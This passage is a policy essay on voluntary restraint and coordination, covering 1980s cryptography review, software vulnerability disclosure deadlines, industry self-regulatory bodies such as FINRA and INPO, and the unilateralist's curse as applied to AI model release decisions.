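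In 1981 the group proposed a voluntary review. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delay it wanted. An author who objected could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal had to comply. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

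Many researchers evidently took part in the scheme in its early years and many others did not, but accounts of the period conflict. Pierce quoted the journalist James Bamford's judgement that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. Wallerstein, however, reported that the NSA had already handled about 46 papers, in a field that published fewer than 100 a year. The agency had raised concerns about only two, and resolved both to everyone's satisfaction. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reported an NSA spokeswoman's statement that the agency approved about 93 per cent of the papers it received.

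Markoff reported on a paper that had circulated despite the system. Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, wrote it while working at Xerox, and it described fast and inexpensive encryption methods. Xerox officials said the NSA had asked them not to publish the paper, but the agency said it had no record of reviewing it. One of Merkle's reviewers gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant who opposed the restriction, and Gilmore sent it to more than 8,000 sites on a computer network. Merkle disagreed with Gilmore's decision to distribute the paper, though Gilmore had committed no crime.

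Inman later recalled that the review "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. The review had suited the field of 1982, in which Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers, most of them colleagues, and one government agency competent to judge their papers. Commercial demand brought in more people, and computer networks let any of them distribute a paper irreversibly. The NSA was also asking authors to accept delays for reasons it could not always explain. Pierce noted that during the Second World War, by comparison, American newspapers generally complied with a voluntary censorship code, which was narrow and listed the kinds of military information to leave out.

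Publication did less harm than Inman had feared. Few people outside governments wanted strong encryption at first, so foreign messages stayed easier to read than the NSA had expected. Decades later, Inman told Stanford Magazine that, facing the same decision again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could provide codes to protect companies' secrets. Cryptographers might have delayed that protection if they had all shared his original caution.

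### From private reports to a 45-day rule

A software vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to make a program do harm, such as handing over passwords. An exploit is code that uses the flaw. The program's maker, or vendor, fixes the flaw with an update called a patch. Once the vendor issues a patch, users still have to install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw.

In 1988, the first major virus outbreak on the internet prompted the US government to fund the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC took reports of flaws and dealt with vendors, but did not publish a flaw until it had a patch. This protected users from attackers who relied on public information, but it let vendors decide how long to take. *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) observed that some vendors ignored reports or repaired flaws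 secretly because they feared bad publicity. Researchers who later worked at Google had let vendors choose the disclosure date for over a decade, and according to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months and some never came.

In the 1990s frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, publishing everything they knew about a flaw, often including an exploit. They posted to mailing lists such as BugTraq, where readers analyzed the flaws in public. Supporters argued that publicity forced vendors to act and let people who ran computer systems protect themselves. Vendors replied that it also taught attackers how to exploit the flaws. There was no agreed notice period. Luening (2000) reported in *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches* that some well-known researchers gave a company only a few hours' warning, while many preferred to work quietly with the vendor and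 announce the patch.

CERT/CC adopted a compromise in October 2000. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced that CERT/CC would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. It might publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the fix required changing an established technical standard. It would tell vendors its plans beforehand and credit whoever found the flaw, but it would not publish exploits. ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000) quoted Hernan as saying that the industry was "moving away from polar extremes". Elias Levy, who moderated BugTraq, called the change a step in the right direction.

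An attempt to write the practice down failed soon afterwards. In October 2001 Scott Culp, the head of Microsoft's security response centre, complained of "information anarchy" and called for responsible disclosure. The following February Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. The draft required a vendor to acknowledge a report within seven days and try to fix the flaw within 30. The vendor could then ask the finder to withhold the details for up to 30 more days while customers installed the patch. The finder should allow extra time to a vendor acting in good faith, and either side could bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC if they disagreed.

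Christey and Wysopal withdrew the draft after a month. Task force members objected that it did not deal with technical protocols, and Christey saw no way to reach consensus (McWilliams, 2002, *Security Bug Disclosure Standard Dead In The Water*). Georgi Guninski, a Bulgarian security consultant, argued that the draft would let vendors distract attention from their own faulty products by calling researchers irresponsible. Many researchers and vendors were already doing what the draft recommended. They disagreed about making it a rule, which vendors might then use against people who departed from it.

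About a decade later, the International Organization for Standardization published two standards on the subject. ISO/IEC 30111 (2013) describes how a vendor should investigate vulnerability reports, and ISO/IEC 29147 (2014) describes how it should receive them and tell the public about fixes. Neither standard set a common deadline for publication.

Bug bounties, which are payments to people who report flaws, gave researchers another reason to approach the vendor first. Netscape offered them for its web browser in 1995, but Christey and Wysopal wrote in 2002 that people who found flaws were still seldom compensated. Google, Microsoft and other large companies later ran bounty programmes. A vendor can pay a bounty for a private report and still be slow to repair the flaw.

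### How a deadline works

In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, including products made by Google's competitors. It gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. Project Zero uses the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" only when the vendor chooses the publication date, and presents its own deadline as an alternative. Other organisations now also use the term for policies with deadlines.

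Without a deadline, a vendor that puts off a repair saves money, while its users carry most of the risk and cannot complain about a flaw they have never heard of. A deadline means the vendor knows when its customers will learn about the flaw, and they will also learn that it had three months to act. The vendor cannot gain time by denying the problem, because the team publishes the details even if the vendor declines to issue a patch. The team also rarely grants extensions, so vendors have little reason to plan on one.

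The finder of a flaw can set a disclosure deadline without anyone's consent. The finder's power to publish alone gives the vendor a reason to cooperate, whereas the physicists' plan of 1939 collapsed because one laboratory could publish alone.

By July 2025, Project Zero had recorded 2,131 flaws under a 90-day deadline and published 95 of them without a patch, so vendors had met the deadline in 95.5 per cent of cases. One vendor responded 40 per cent faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are the team's own figures and have no comparison group, so other pressures on vendors may explain part of the improvement. Even so, the improvement on the earlier delays of six months or more is large.

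Project Zero argues that the few unpatched flaws it publishes do little to help attackers. An attack usually requires combining several flaws, and anyone skilled enough to complete one from a published report could probably find other flaws to use. The team also thinks attackers often know about a flaw before the vendor does. It accepts that some vendors have prioritized its reports over those without a deadline, and it hopes more researchers will set deadlines so that vendors have to rank flaws by seriousness.

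The team adjusted the rule as problems appeared. In 2015 it began allowing 14 extra days when a patch was nearly ready, because some vendors' monthly updates had fallen just after the deadline. From 2021, when a vendor fixed a flaw on time, the team waited 30 days after the fix before giving details, so that users could install the patch. In July 2025 the team announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would name the vendor and product but give no technical details (Willis, 2025). Many patches have to pass through several companies before they reach users. A phone's chip maker may repair its software promptly, but the phone's owner remains exposed until the phone company includes the repair in an update. An early public notice lets the phone company ask the chip maker about the flaw.

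### Whether disclosure speeds up patches, and attacks

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, tested the central claim with records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, which ran BugTraq. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137 per cent more likely to patch, and that immediate disclosure brought a patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than others. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC was not handling, perhaps because they valued its analysis and already had contacts there. This suggests that a trusted intermediary helps in ways that the threat of publicity does not.

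The effect of publicity is hard to isolate because researchers do not choose at random which flaws to publish. A researcher may publish a flaw because they expect the vendor to be slow, which would make disclosure look less effective than it is. Easily repaired flaws might also become public sooner, which would make it look more effective. Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software data, plotted how long flaws in the same team's data stayed unpatched, and questioned the common belief that publicity makes vendors hurry. The records date from 2001 to 2003, before automatic updates were common, so the figure of 29 days may not apply to vendors today.

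Other evidence suggests that publication helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that fully disclosed flaws had a higher risk of a first attack than flaws disclosed to a limited audience, and that attacks on them spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. Kenna Security, which sells vulnerability management tools, and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 flaws that attackers had used. They concluded that publishing an exploit before the patch gave criminals a head start and did not make vendors hurry, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*.

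The results are compatible if the effect of disclosure depends on what is published. Vendors may respond to public knowledge that a flaw exists, while working exploit code mainly helps attackers. CERT/CC's policy of publishing flaws but not exploits fits that reading. None of these studies shows whether users are better off overall, which depends on how quickly vendors write patches and how quickly users install them. A deadline has an advantage over immediate disclosure because, if the threat of publication works, a patch is usually available by the time attackers can read the details.

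### AI shortens the deadlines

The 90-day deadline rested on the assumption that other people were unlikely to find the same flaw before it expired. By late 2026 AI models had made this assumption unsafe. Silvanovich (2026) explained in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year, and that attackers could use similar models. Attackers could also work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding details for 30 days after a patch no longer protected anyone. Project Zero dropped that delay and announced that it would shorten its deadline in stages.

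Vendors persuaded the team not to shorten the deadline all at once. They warned that a sudden cut would expose users to unrepaired flaws while companies were still improving their procedures. They also expected to prioritize minor flaws with deadlines over serious flaws without them, and thought some companies would stop trying if they could not meet a deadline.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gave similar reasons for shortening the deadlines on flaws its models find in other people's software. The company also acknowledged that it had not published some serious flaws already past its existing 90-day deadline, and it gave the people responsible for that software 30 more days. A deadline motivates vendors only if they expect the finder to keep to it, and keeping to it may become harder as AI produces more reports than volunteer maintainers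 of free software can handle.

| Policy | From | When the details become public |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | October 2000 | 45 days after the report |
| Project Zero | 2014 | 90 days after the report at the latest |
| Project Zero | 2021 | 30 days after a timely fix, or at 90 days without one |
| Project Zero | November 2026 | 90 days after the report in almost every case, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 |
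| Anthropic | January 2027 | 30 days after the report for serious flaws, 45 for others, with more time where a repair is unusually hard |

OpenAI chose a less rigid approach. Its five-stage plan of October 2026 lets a program's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026). The developers therefore agree that the vendor should hear first, but they have not settled on a single timetable.

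### Flaws in AI models

These 2026 policies cover flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. Flaws in the models themselves are harder to handle this way, although the 2002 draft defined a vulnerability broadly enough to include a product's "behavior, output, outcome or event" if it increased risk.

Coordinated disclosure, with a private report and a deadline, works best for faults in hosted models. If a researcher reports a jailbreak, a request worded so that a chatbot ignores its safety training, the developer can reproduce the problem and change the model or its filters, and every user gets the change at once. The researcher and the developer may still disagree about whether the repair is complete, since a filter that blocks one wording can miss another. Silvanovich reported that even with ordinary software, the team often exchanged several messages with a vendor before they agreed that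 a flaw was fixed. Under the November 2026 policy, publication no longer depends on whether the repair is complete.

Like the phone makers Willis described, companies that have built products on open weights wait for a repair from their supplier, in this case the model's developer. But the developer may not know who these companies are, and the companies may have altered the model so much that the repair no longer works on it.

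A dangerous capability may have no patch. If a model can help someone make a more harmful virus, it may be drawing on the same knowledge that makes it useful to biologists. Most of the people at risk are not the developer's customers, and the best defences, such as vaccines or checks on orders for synthetic DNA, depend on governments and other companies. Giving the developer 90 days would not produce a vaccine. A researcher also has less power to hurry the developer by threatening to publish, because publication would endanger the public more than the company. The bird flu papers of 2011 posed the same difficulty.

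Hacking ability is a partial exception, because software makers can repair the flaws that a model might exploit if they are warned. Anthropic's Project Glasswing relied on this in 2026, when it gave selected organisations early use of a powerful model to find and fix such flaws. Coordination takes longer when more companies have to act. For example, Project Zero kept Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of flaws in widely used computer processors, private for 216 days after reporting them.

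Several developers' models may also share a flaw, since a jailbreak that works on one often works on others. If a researcher tells only one company, the others have to find the flaw themselves. The 2002 draft addressed the equivalent problem in software by requiring a vendor that knew other companies used the same code to notify them or a coordinator.

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who included specialists in AI, software security and law, proposed a similar system for general-purpose AI. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules when testing models. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of problems, not just security flaws in the narrow sense, and would promise not to take legal action against people who tested their models in good faith. The proposal also included shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.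 This would supply the reporting channel that the Stanford report of 2021 had found missing.

The proposal would do more to reduce duplicated work in finding harms than to prevent a dangerous release, because outsiders usually cannot test a model until they have access to it. It could still inform the next release if developers read one another's reports. They would have to agree on what to share, and a company might hesitate to tell a rival about a weakness that the rival could advertise. CERT/CC had an advantage here because it sold no competing software.

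## Industry bodies that set rules for competitors, 1938 to 2025

Competing companies have sometimes created a common body to write rules for them, check that they comply and punish those that do not. Such a self-regulatory organisation may work alone or under a government regulator. Companies usually create one because they share a reputation. After a serious accident at one chemical plant or reactor, customers, neighbours and legislators may turn against the whole industry, including its careful companies.

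Companies that share a reputation have a reason to want rules but less reason to obey them, because each benefits from its rivals' good conduct whatever it does itself. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, called this free riding and named two related problems: badly run companies may join a respected body to disguise their record (adverse selection), and members may stop making an effort once they have joined if nobody checks (moral hazard). The bodies set up by stockbrokers, nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers and makers of synthetic DNA all faced these problems, but had very different powers.

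### Brokers

Groups of American traders had made rules for their own members since the 1790s. After the crash of 1929, Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to supervise the stock exchanges, which continued to police their members. But many dealers traded outside the exchanges. The Maloney Act of 1938 let these dealers form associations that would write and enforce rules under the SEC's supervision. According to *Our History*, by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), this arrangement drew on the industry's expertise and spared taxpayers the cost of a larger SEC. William Douglas, who chaired the SEC while Congress considered the act, thought the government should hold its power in reserve, like a shotgun "behind the door", and hope never to use it. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), registered with the SEC in August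 1939.

The NASD had 2,616 member firms by the end of 1939. The act gave firms a financial reason to join by letting members trade at wholesale prices while outsiders paid retail. The SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* calls this "government-sanctioned cartelization". Joining a self-regulatory organisation of this kind later became compulsory for brokers. Judge Justin Walker explained in a 2023 concurring opinion at the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, that such an organisation enforces federal securities law as well as its own rules.

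Compulsory membership makes expulsion a severe penalty, since an expelled firm has to leave the business. FINRA rarely expels firms. It had 3,184 member firms at the end of 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*. The yearly figures in FINRA's *Key Statistics* add up to 19 firms expelled and 1,102 individuals barred between 2020 and 2024. In 2024, FINRA ordered offenders to pay $75.6 million in fines and surrendered profits.

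A body with this much power needs a supervisor. In 2022 FINRA penalised the broker Alpine Securities and ordered it to stop breaking the rules. It later decided that Alpine had disobeyed and immediately expelled it. Alpine argued in court that FINRA was unconstitutional. In November 2024 the appeals court did not decide that question but ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision, as Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) explains. The court reasoned that Alpine might otherwise be out of business before the SEC could correct a mistake.

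The greater danger may be that members gain control of the body. In 1996 the SEC found that the NASD had failed to oversee the Nasdaq stock market, which it then owned, and that Nasdaq's large dealers had unduly influenced the NASD's regulatory work. The industry was able to weaken its regulator even though membership, penalties and a government supervisor were all in place. The SEC made the NASD accept 14 undertakings, including substantial public representation in its governance.

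In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry representatives outnumber public ones on its board again, by one or two seats. FINRA argued that the old conflict of interest ended when the NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that the board would benefit from more industry expertise, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) reports that executives of small brokers have complained for years that FINRA pursues them because they cannot afford to fight back.

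FINRA's penalties show that it enforces its rules, but not how much safer this makes investors. Every broker must belong to a body like FINRA, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members.

### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American nuclear operators responded that year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though no law required it. An early account, Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, put its annual budget at $11 million and described plans for safety criteria, training courses and a yearly inspection of each plant. Three decades later INPO was inspecting all 104 American reactors every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The reactors belonged to 26 companies and stood on 66 sites.

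INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff on loan from other plants, who know where problems are likely to be. The inspectors give each plant a confidential numerical grade and discuss the results with the company's chief executive. In a set of slides, James Ellis, INPO's president in 2010, listed the reasons INPO works, including the involvement of chief executives, a concern with nuclear safety "and nothing else", blunt language, pressure from the rest of the industry and the effect on insurance rates.

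Insurance also ties the companies together. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs insurance for nuclear accidents, operators in effect insure one another, so a disaster at one plant costs them all money. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that Three Mile Island made operators realise this. He adds that INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but an operator that didn't join would find it nearly impossible to insure its plants.

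The operators also expected a second accident to turn the public and the government against all of them. A plant cannot run without government permission, and an accident at any plant could put that permission at risk for the others, so a well-run company had good reason to care about the worst-run plant in the country. Joseph Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* after this mutual dependence, and he judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

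Rees also called the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO could not close a plant, but it could tell the commission what it had found. By 2000 it had done so twice, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. Operators knew INPO might report them if they ignored its private criticism, so that criticism probably had more force than these two cases suggest.

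Wolak and Taylor, who compared the regulation of nuclear and financial risk, also credited INPO with comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives. But INPO's own contribution is hard to isolate because all the operators joined at about the same time, so nobody can compare members with non-members, and the government regulator was at work throughout. Confidential grades may make staff more candid with inspectors, but they prevent the public from checking the results. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, later opposed replacing some government inspections with the operators' own assessments, arguing that independent inspectors find hidden defects that other routine checks may miss.

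After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended an institute similar to INPO for the oil industry. The commission thought the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote many of the industry's safety standards, could not set them reliably because it was also the industry's main lobbyist, according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*. The commission's co-chairman, William Reilly, told reporters that any new body would have to supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

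### Chemicals

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the proportion of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Polls suggested that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership. The association's 180 or so members produced most of the industry's output.

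Responsible Care had ten principles, six codes and more than 100 recommended practices. The codes described what companies should organise without specifying the results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste but set no amount, so a company might comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but as of 2000 it had never done so.

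King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. The programme might still have worked if companies were embarrassed in front of their peers, came to share new values or learned better methods from one another. In that case, members should have cut pollution faster than other companies. If members were using the programme as cover, they should have cut it more slowly.

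The study covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 to 160 of the companies were members at a time, but they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox used the emissions figures that American law required plants to report, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. For each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. A plant's score was its actual emissions minus this estimate, and a company counted as improving if the average score of its plants fell.

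Members improved no faster than non-members, and in one analysis they improved more slowly. A stricter analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, found no significant effect in either direction, so King and Lenox were cautious about saying that the programme had done harm. They also found that members had tended to be dirtier than similar companies already, as adverse selection would predict, although members may have reported their emissions more carefully. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could point to real progress while doing no better than companies outside the programme.

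Companies choose whether to join, so if those that find pollution hardest to reduce are the most likely to do so, the programme will look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by using conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might persuade a company to join, but should not directly change what its plant in Louisiana emits. They studied 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and again found that members had not reduced pollution relative to comparable plants. In some versions of the analysis, members' air pollution rose by 7 to 9 per cent relative to the others, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal improvement.

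The same researchers reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent, though another method gave a much smaller effect of 0.66 accidents. *Irresponsible Care*, a report by the campaign group PIRG, reported that the number of accidents at member companies had not fallen since 1990, but it did not compare them with other companies. Members may have taken accidents more seriously than routine pollution because an explosion is expensive and alarms the public, whereas few people notice slightly higher emissions.

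Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began. The companies wanted this, but it shows a weakness in relying on a shared reputation. King and Lenox pointed out that a trade association can help its members by changing what people think of them, even if the underlying problem remains.

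From 2005 the association required outside auditors to certify every member. The auditors visited headquarters and a sample of plants, and companies had to renew the certificate every three years (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013, a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). In the finished article, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic also found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, 2018).

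The most likely explanation is that auditors confirmed a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but the certificate did not require it to reach any particular level of emissions. Certification may also have had less left to change, because government rules covered 75 per cent of the programme's activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

### Synthetic DNA

Several companies make DNA to order from genetic sequences that customers send them, and a skilled person might be able to use that DNA to build a dangerous virus. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a flat in London. Three years later five leading suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts.

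Members follow a common protocol. They compare the complete sequence of every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens and public genetic databases, and they check who the customer is. The US government published similar guidance in 2010, but companies do not have to follow it. Nine months after President Trump's order to revise the screening rules, AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) still described screening as voluntary.

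Before joining the consortium, a company must show that it can screen orders, but EBRC found that nobody had to retest it later. Such a test is also hard to design, because experts disagree about which sequences are dangerous. As a first step towards a common test, a consortium working group asked four developers of screening software to assess sequences from three groups of controlled organisms. Its report, *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*, attributed the difficulty to the breadth of biological risks and to ambiguous definitions.

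The consortium's five founders had about 80 per cent of the market in 2009, according to European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009). It later grew to 23 members, but IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* still put its share at roughly 80 per cent. Making 80 per cent of chemical production cleaner would reduce total pollution, but DNA screening offers less protection at the same coverage because a determined buyer can look for a supplier that does not screen. Members' checks will catch a careless buyer and make a malicious one search harder. Suppliers outside the consortium also avoid the cost of screening, so they may be able to charge less.

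AEI argued that applying the same rules to every supplier would support innovation and help prevent regulatory capture, in which companies steer regulation to their own advantage. Rules that only the largest suppliers could afford to follow might instead hinder innovation and make capture more likely.

### Why some bodies worked better

| Body | Membership | Who checks | Strongest consequence | Record |
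|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Compulsory for brokers | FINRA, under the SEC | Expulsion from the industry | Regular penalties, but a serious failure in the 1990s |
| INPO | All US nuclear operators | Visiting experts, including staff from other plants | Report to a regulator that can close the plant | Credited with large safety gains, without a comparison group |
| Responsible Care | Members of the trade association | The companies, then outside auditors from 2005 | Expulsion from the association, unused by 2000 | No measurable cut in pollution; mixed evidence on accidents |
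| Gene synthesis consortium | Voluntary, about 80 per cent of the market | A test on joining | None that stops a company selling DNA | Not measured |

A company that failed to meet FINRA's or INPO's standards could face serious penalties, and both bodies drew that power partly from the government. FINRA can expel a firm from the industry because the law requires brokers to belong to a body like it. INPO depends on a regulator that can close plants. Under Responsible Care, the only penalty available was expulsion from a trade association, and antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors may impose on one another. From this contrast, King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry but know enough to judge it.

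Inspection also matters, but Responsible Care's record after 2005 suggests that it achieves little if inspectors only examine paperwork and companies with poor results face no consequences. Covering every company matters most where a single careless one can defeat the whole arrangement, as in DNA synthesis.

Four bodies are too few to show which of these features is essential. INPO had several advantages at once, including few member companies and government regulation that limited competition between them, so a nuclear operator lost little by showing its methods to another company's engineers. The stronger arrangements also had drawbacks. The Maloney Act gave the NASD's members a price advantage over outsiders, and the power to expel dishonest firms could also be used to keep out competitors.

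Like nuclear operators, leading AI developers are few, but AI developers compete much harder and would have more to lose by letting a rival's engineers inspect a model before release. Developers of open-weight models are more like the DNA suppliers, because someone who wants a model without safeguards needs only one developer to publish it. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have to deal with both problems.

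Developers would also need to agree on something to measure. American law required every sizeable chemical plant to report its emissions each year, whether or not it belonged to Responsible Care, so researchers could show that the program was not reducing pollution. King and Lenox doubted that anyone could do a similar study in most other industries. Without comparable reports on the harms that follow AI releases, a weak standards body could look successful for years, especially if the whole industry was improving for other reasons.

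## What formal models say about deciding alone, 2016 to 2026

The physicists, biologists and companies that tried to restrain themselves differed in many ways, so their histories cannot show how much trouble comes simply from having several people who can each act alone. A formal model can isolate that factor by working out what follows from a few stated assumptions. The result applies to AI developers only as far as the assumptions do.

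### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits for hunting and expected them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin as an example of the unilateralist's curse, which can arise even when everyone means well.

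Applied to AI, their model has N developers who could each release an AI system of the same value to society. The value is positive if the benefits outweigh the harms and negative if they do not, but nobody knows the true value. Each developer's estimate equals the true value plus an independent random error. The developers care only about the common good, and each releases the system if its own estimate is above zero.

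Let p be the probability that one developer wrongly judges a harmful model to be beneficial. That developer holds back with probability 1 − p, and all N hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one of them releases the model is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the true value of releasing a model is −1 and the errors in developers' estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of estimates fall within one unit of the truth. A developer releases the model only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one developer releases it is 29 per cent with two developers, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten. The chance rises even though each developer is as careful as before, because the outcome for everyone depends on the most optimistic estimate.

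Developers can correct for this by setting their release threshold above zero. For five developers to be as cautious together as one alone, each must wait for an estimate of about +0.83, which cuts its own chance of releasing the model to 3.4 per cent. If the model is good, with a true value of +1, at least one of the five will still release it 98.5 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for a lone developer with a threshold of zero.

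The figure of +0.83 is right only if the true value is −1, and the developers would not know the true value. Bostrom and colleagues instead looked for the threshold that gives the best average result when true values are normally distributed around zero. That threshold was 0.54 for two people and 1 for four.

The assumption that developers err independently is probably the model's weakest when it is applied to AI. Developers that rely on the same public benchmarks will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors are identical, they all release the harmful model or none does, so the chance of release is 16 per cent whether there is one developer or a hundred. If half the variation in their errors is common to all five developers, the chance is 41 per cent. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse without improving any developer's judgement.

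Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepted the argument but doubted that it matters everywhere. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite early signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Markets likewise depend on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think worthless. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he put future AI in all three categories.

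His argument also applies differently to hosted and open-weight models, because a later check can work for a hosted model but not for an open-weight release. If five developers acting alone would release a harmful model 58 per cent of the time, but a later check stopped nine in ten of those releases before they did damage, damage would occur about 6 per cent of the time.

### Deciding together, and the opposite mistake

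Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, under which people who can act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They described several ways to follow the principle.

People can share their evidence and reasoning before they decide. This may be impractical if they do not know who else faces the same decision, and sometimes sharing the evidence is itself dangerous. People can also correct their own estimates, as bidders do at auctions. The winning bidder has probably made the highest estimate of the item's value, so a sensible bidder offers less than their estimate suggests. A developer could similarly ask what a model is likely to be worth if every other developer has decided against releasing it.

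The remaining approach, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought", is to let the group decide while each member keeps its own opinion. The group might defer to a law or an institution, or hold a vote. If members cannot communicate, each can imagine a vote and act only if it expects a majority to favor acting. Even an arbitrary rule that the tallest person decides would remove the effect of group size, though nobody is likely to adopt it.

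The table compares decision rules for five developers with independent errors, using the same numbers as before.

| Who decides | Harmful model (−1) released | Beneficial model (+1) released |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer, with an estimate above 0 | 58% | Over 99% |
| Any developer, with an estimate above 0.83 | 16% | 99% |
| One developer, chosen arbitrarily | 16% | 84% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 97% |
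| The average of all five estimates | 1% | 99% |
| All five must agree | Under 1% | 42% |

Majority voting and averaging do well because independent errors tend to cancel. But if all five developers made the same error, every rule with a threshold of zero would release the harmful model 16 per cent of the time. The case for a joint decision is therefore strongest when developers make their estimates separately and by different methods.

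The last row shows the reverse of the curse. When any one of the five can block a release, the most pessimistic estimate determines the outcome, and the group withholds a beneficial model 58 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compared this with the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A standards body that needed every developer's consent would risk the same mistake. It would also have trouble tightening a rule, since any member could block the change.

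A vote also requires deciding who takes part. If only those able to release a model can vote, the vote excludes most of the people the release would affect. It also excludes developers that chose not to build such a model because they thought it too dangerous, which tilts the vote towards release. But a developer that intends to ignore the result has a weak claim to influence everyone else's decision.

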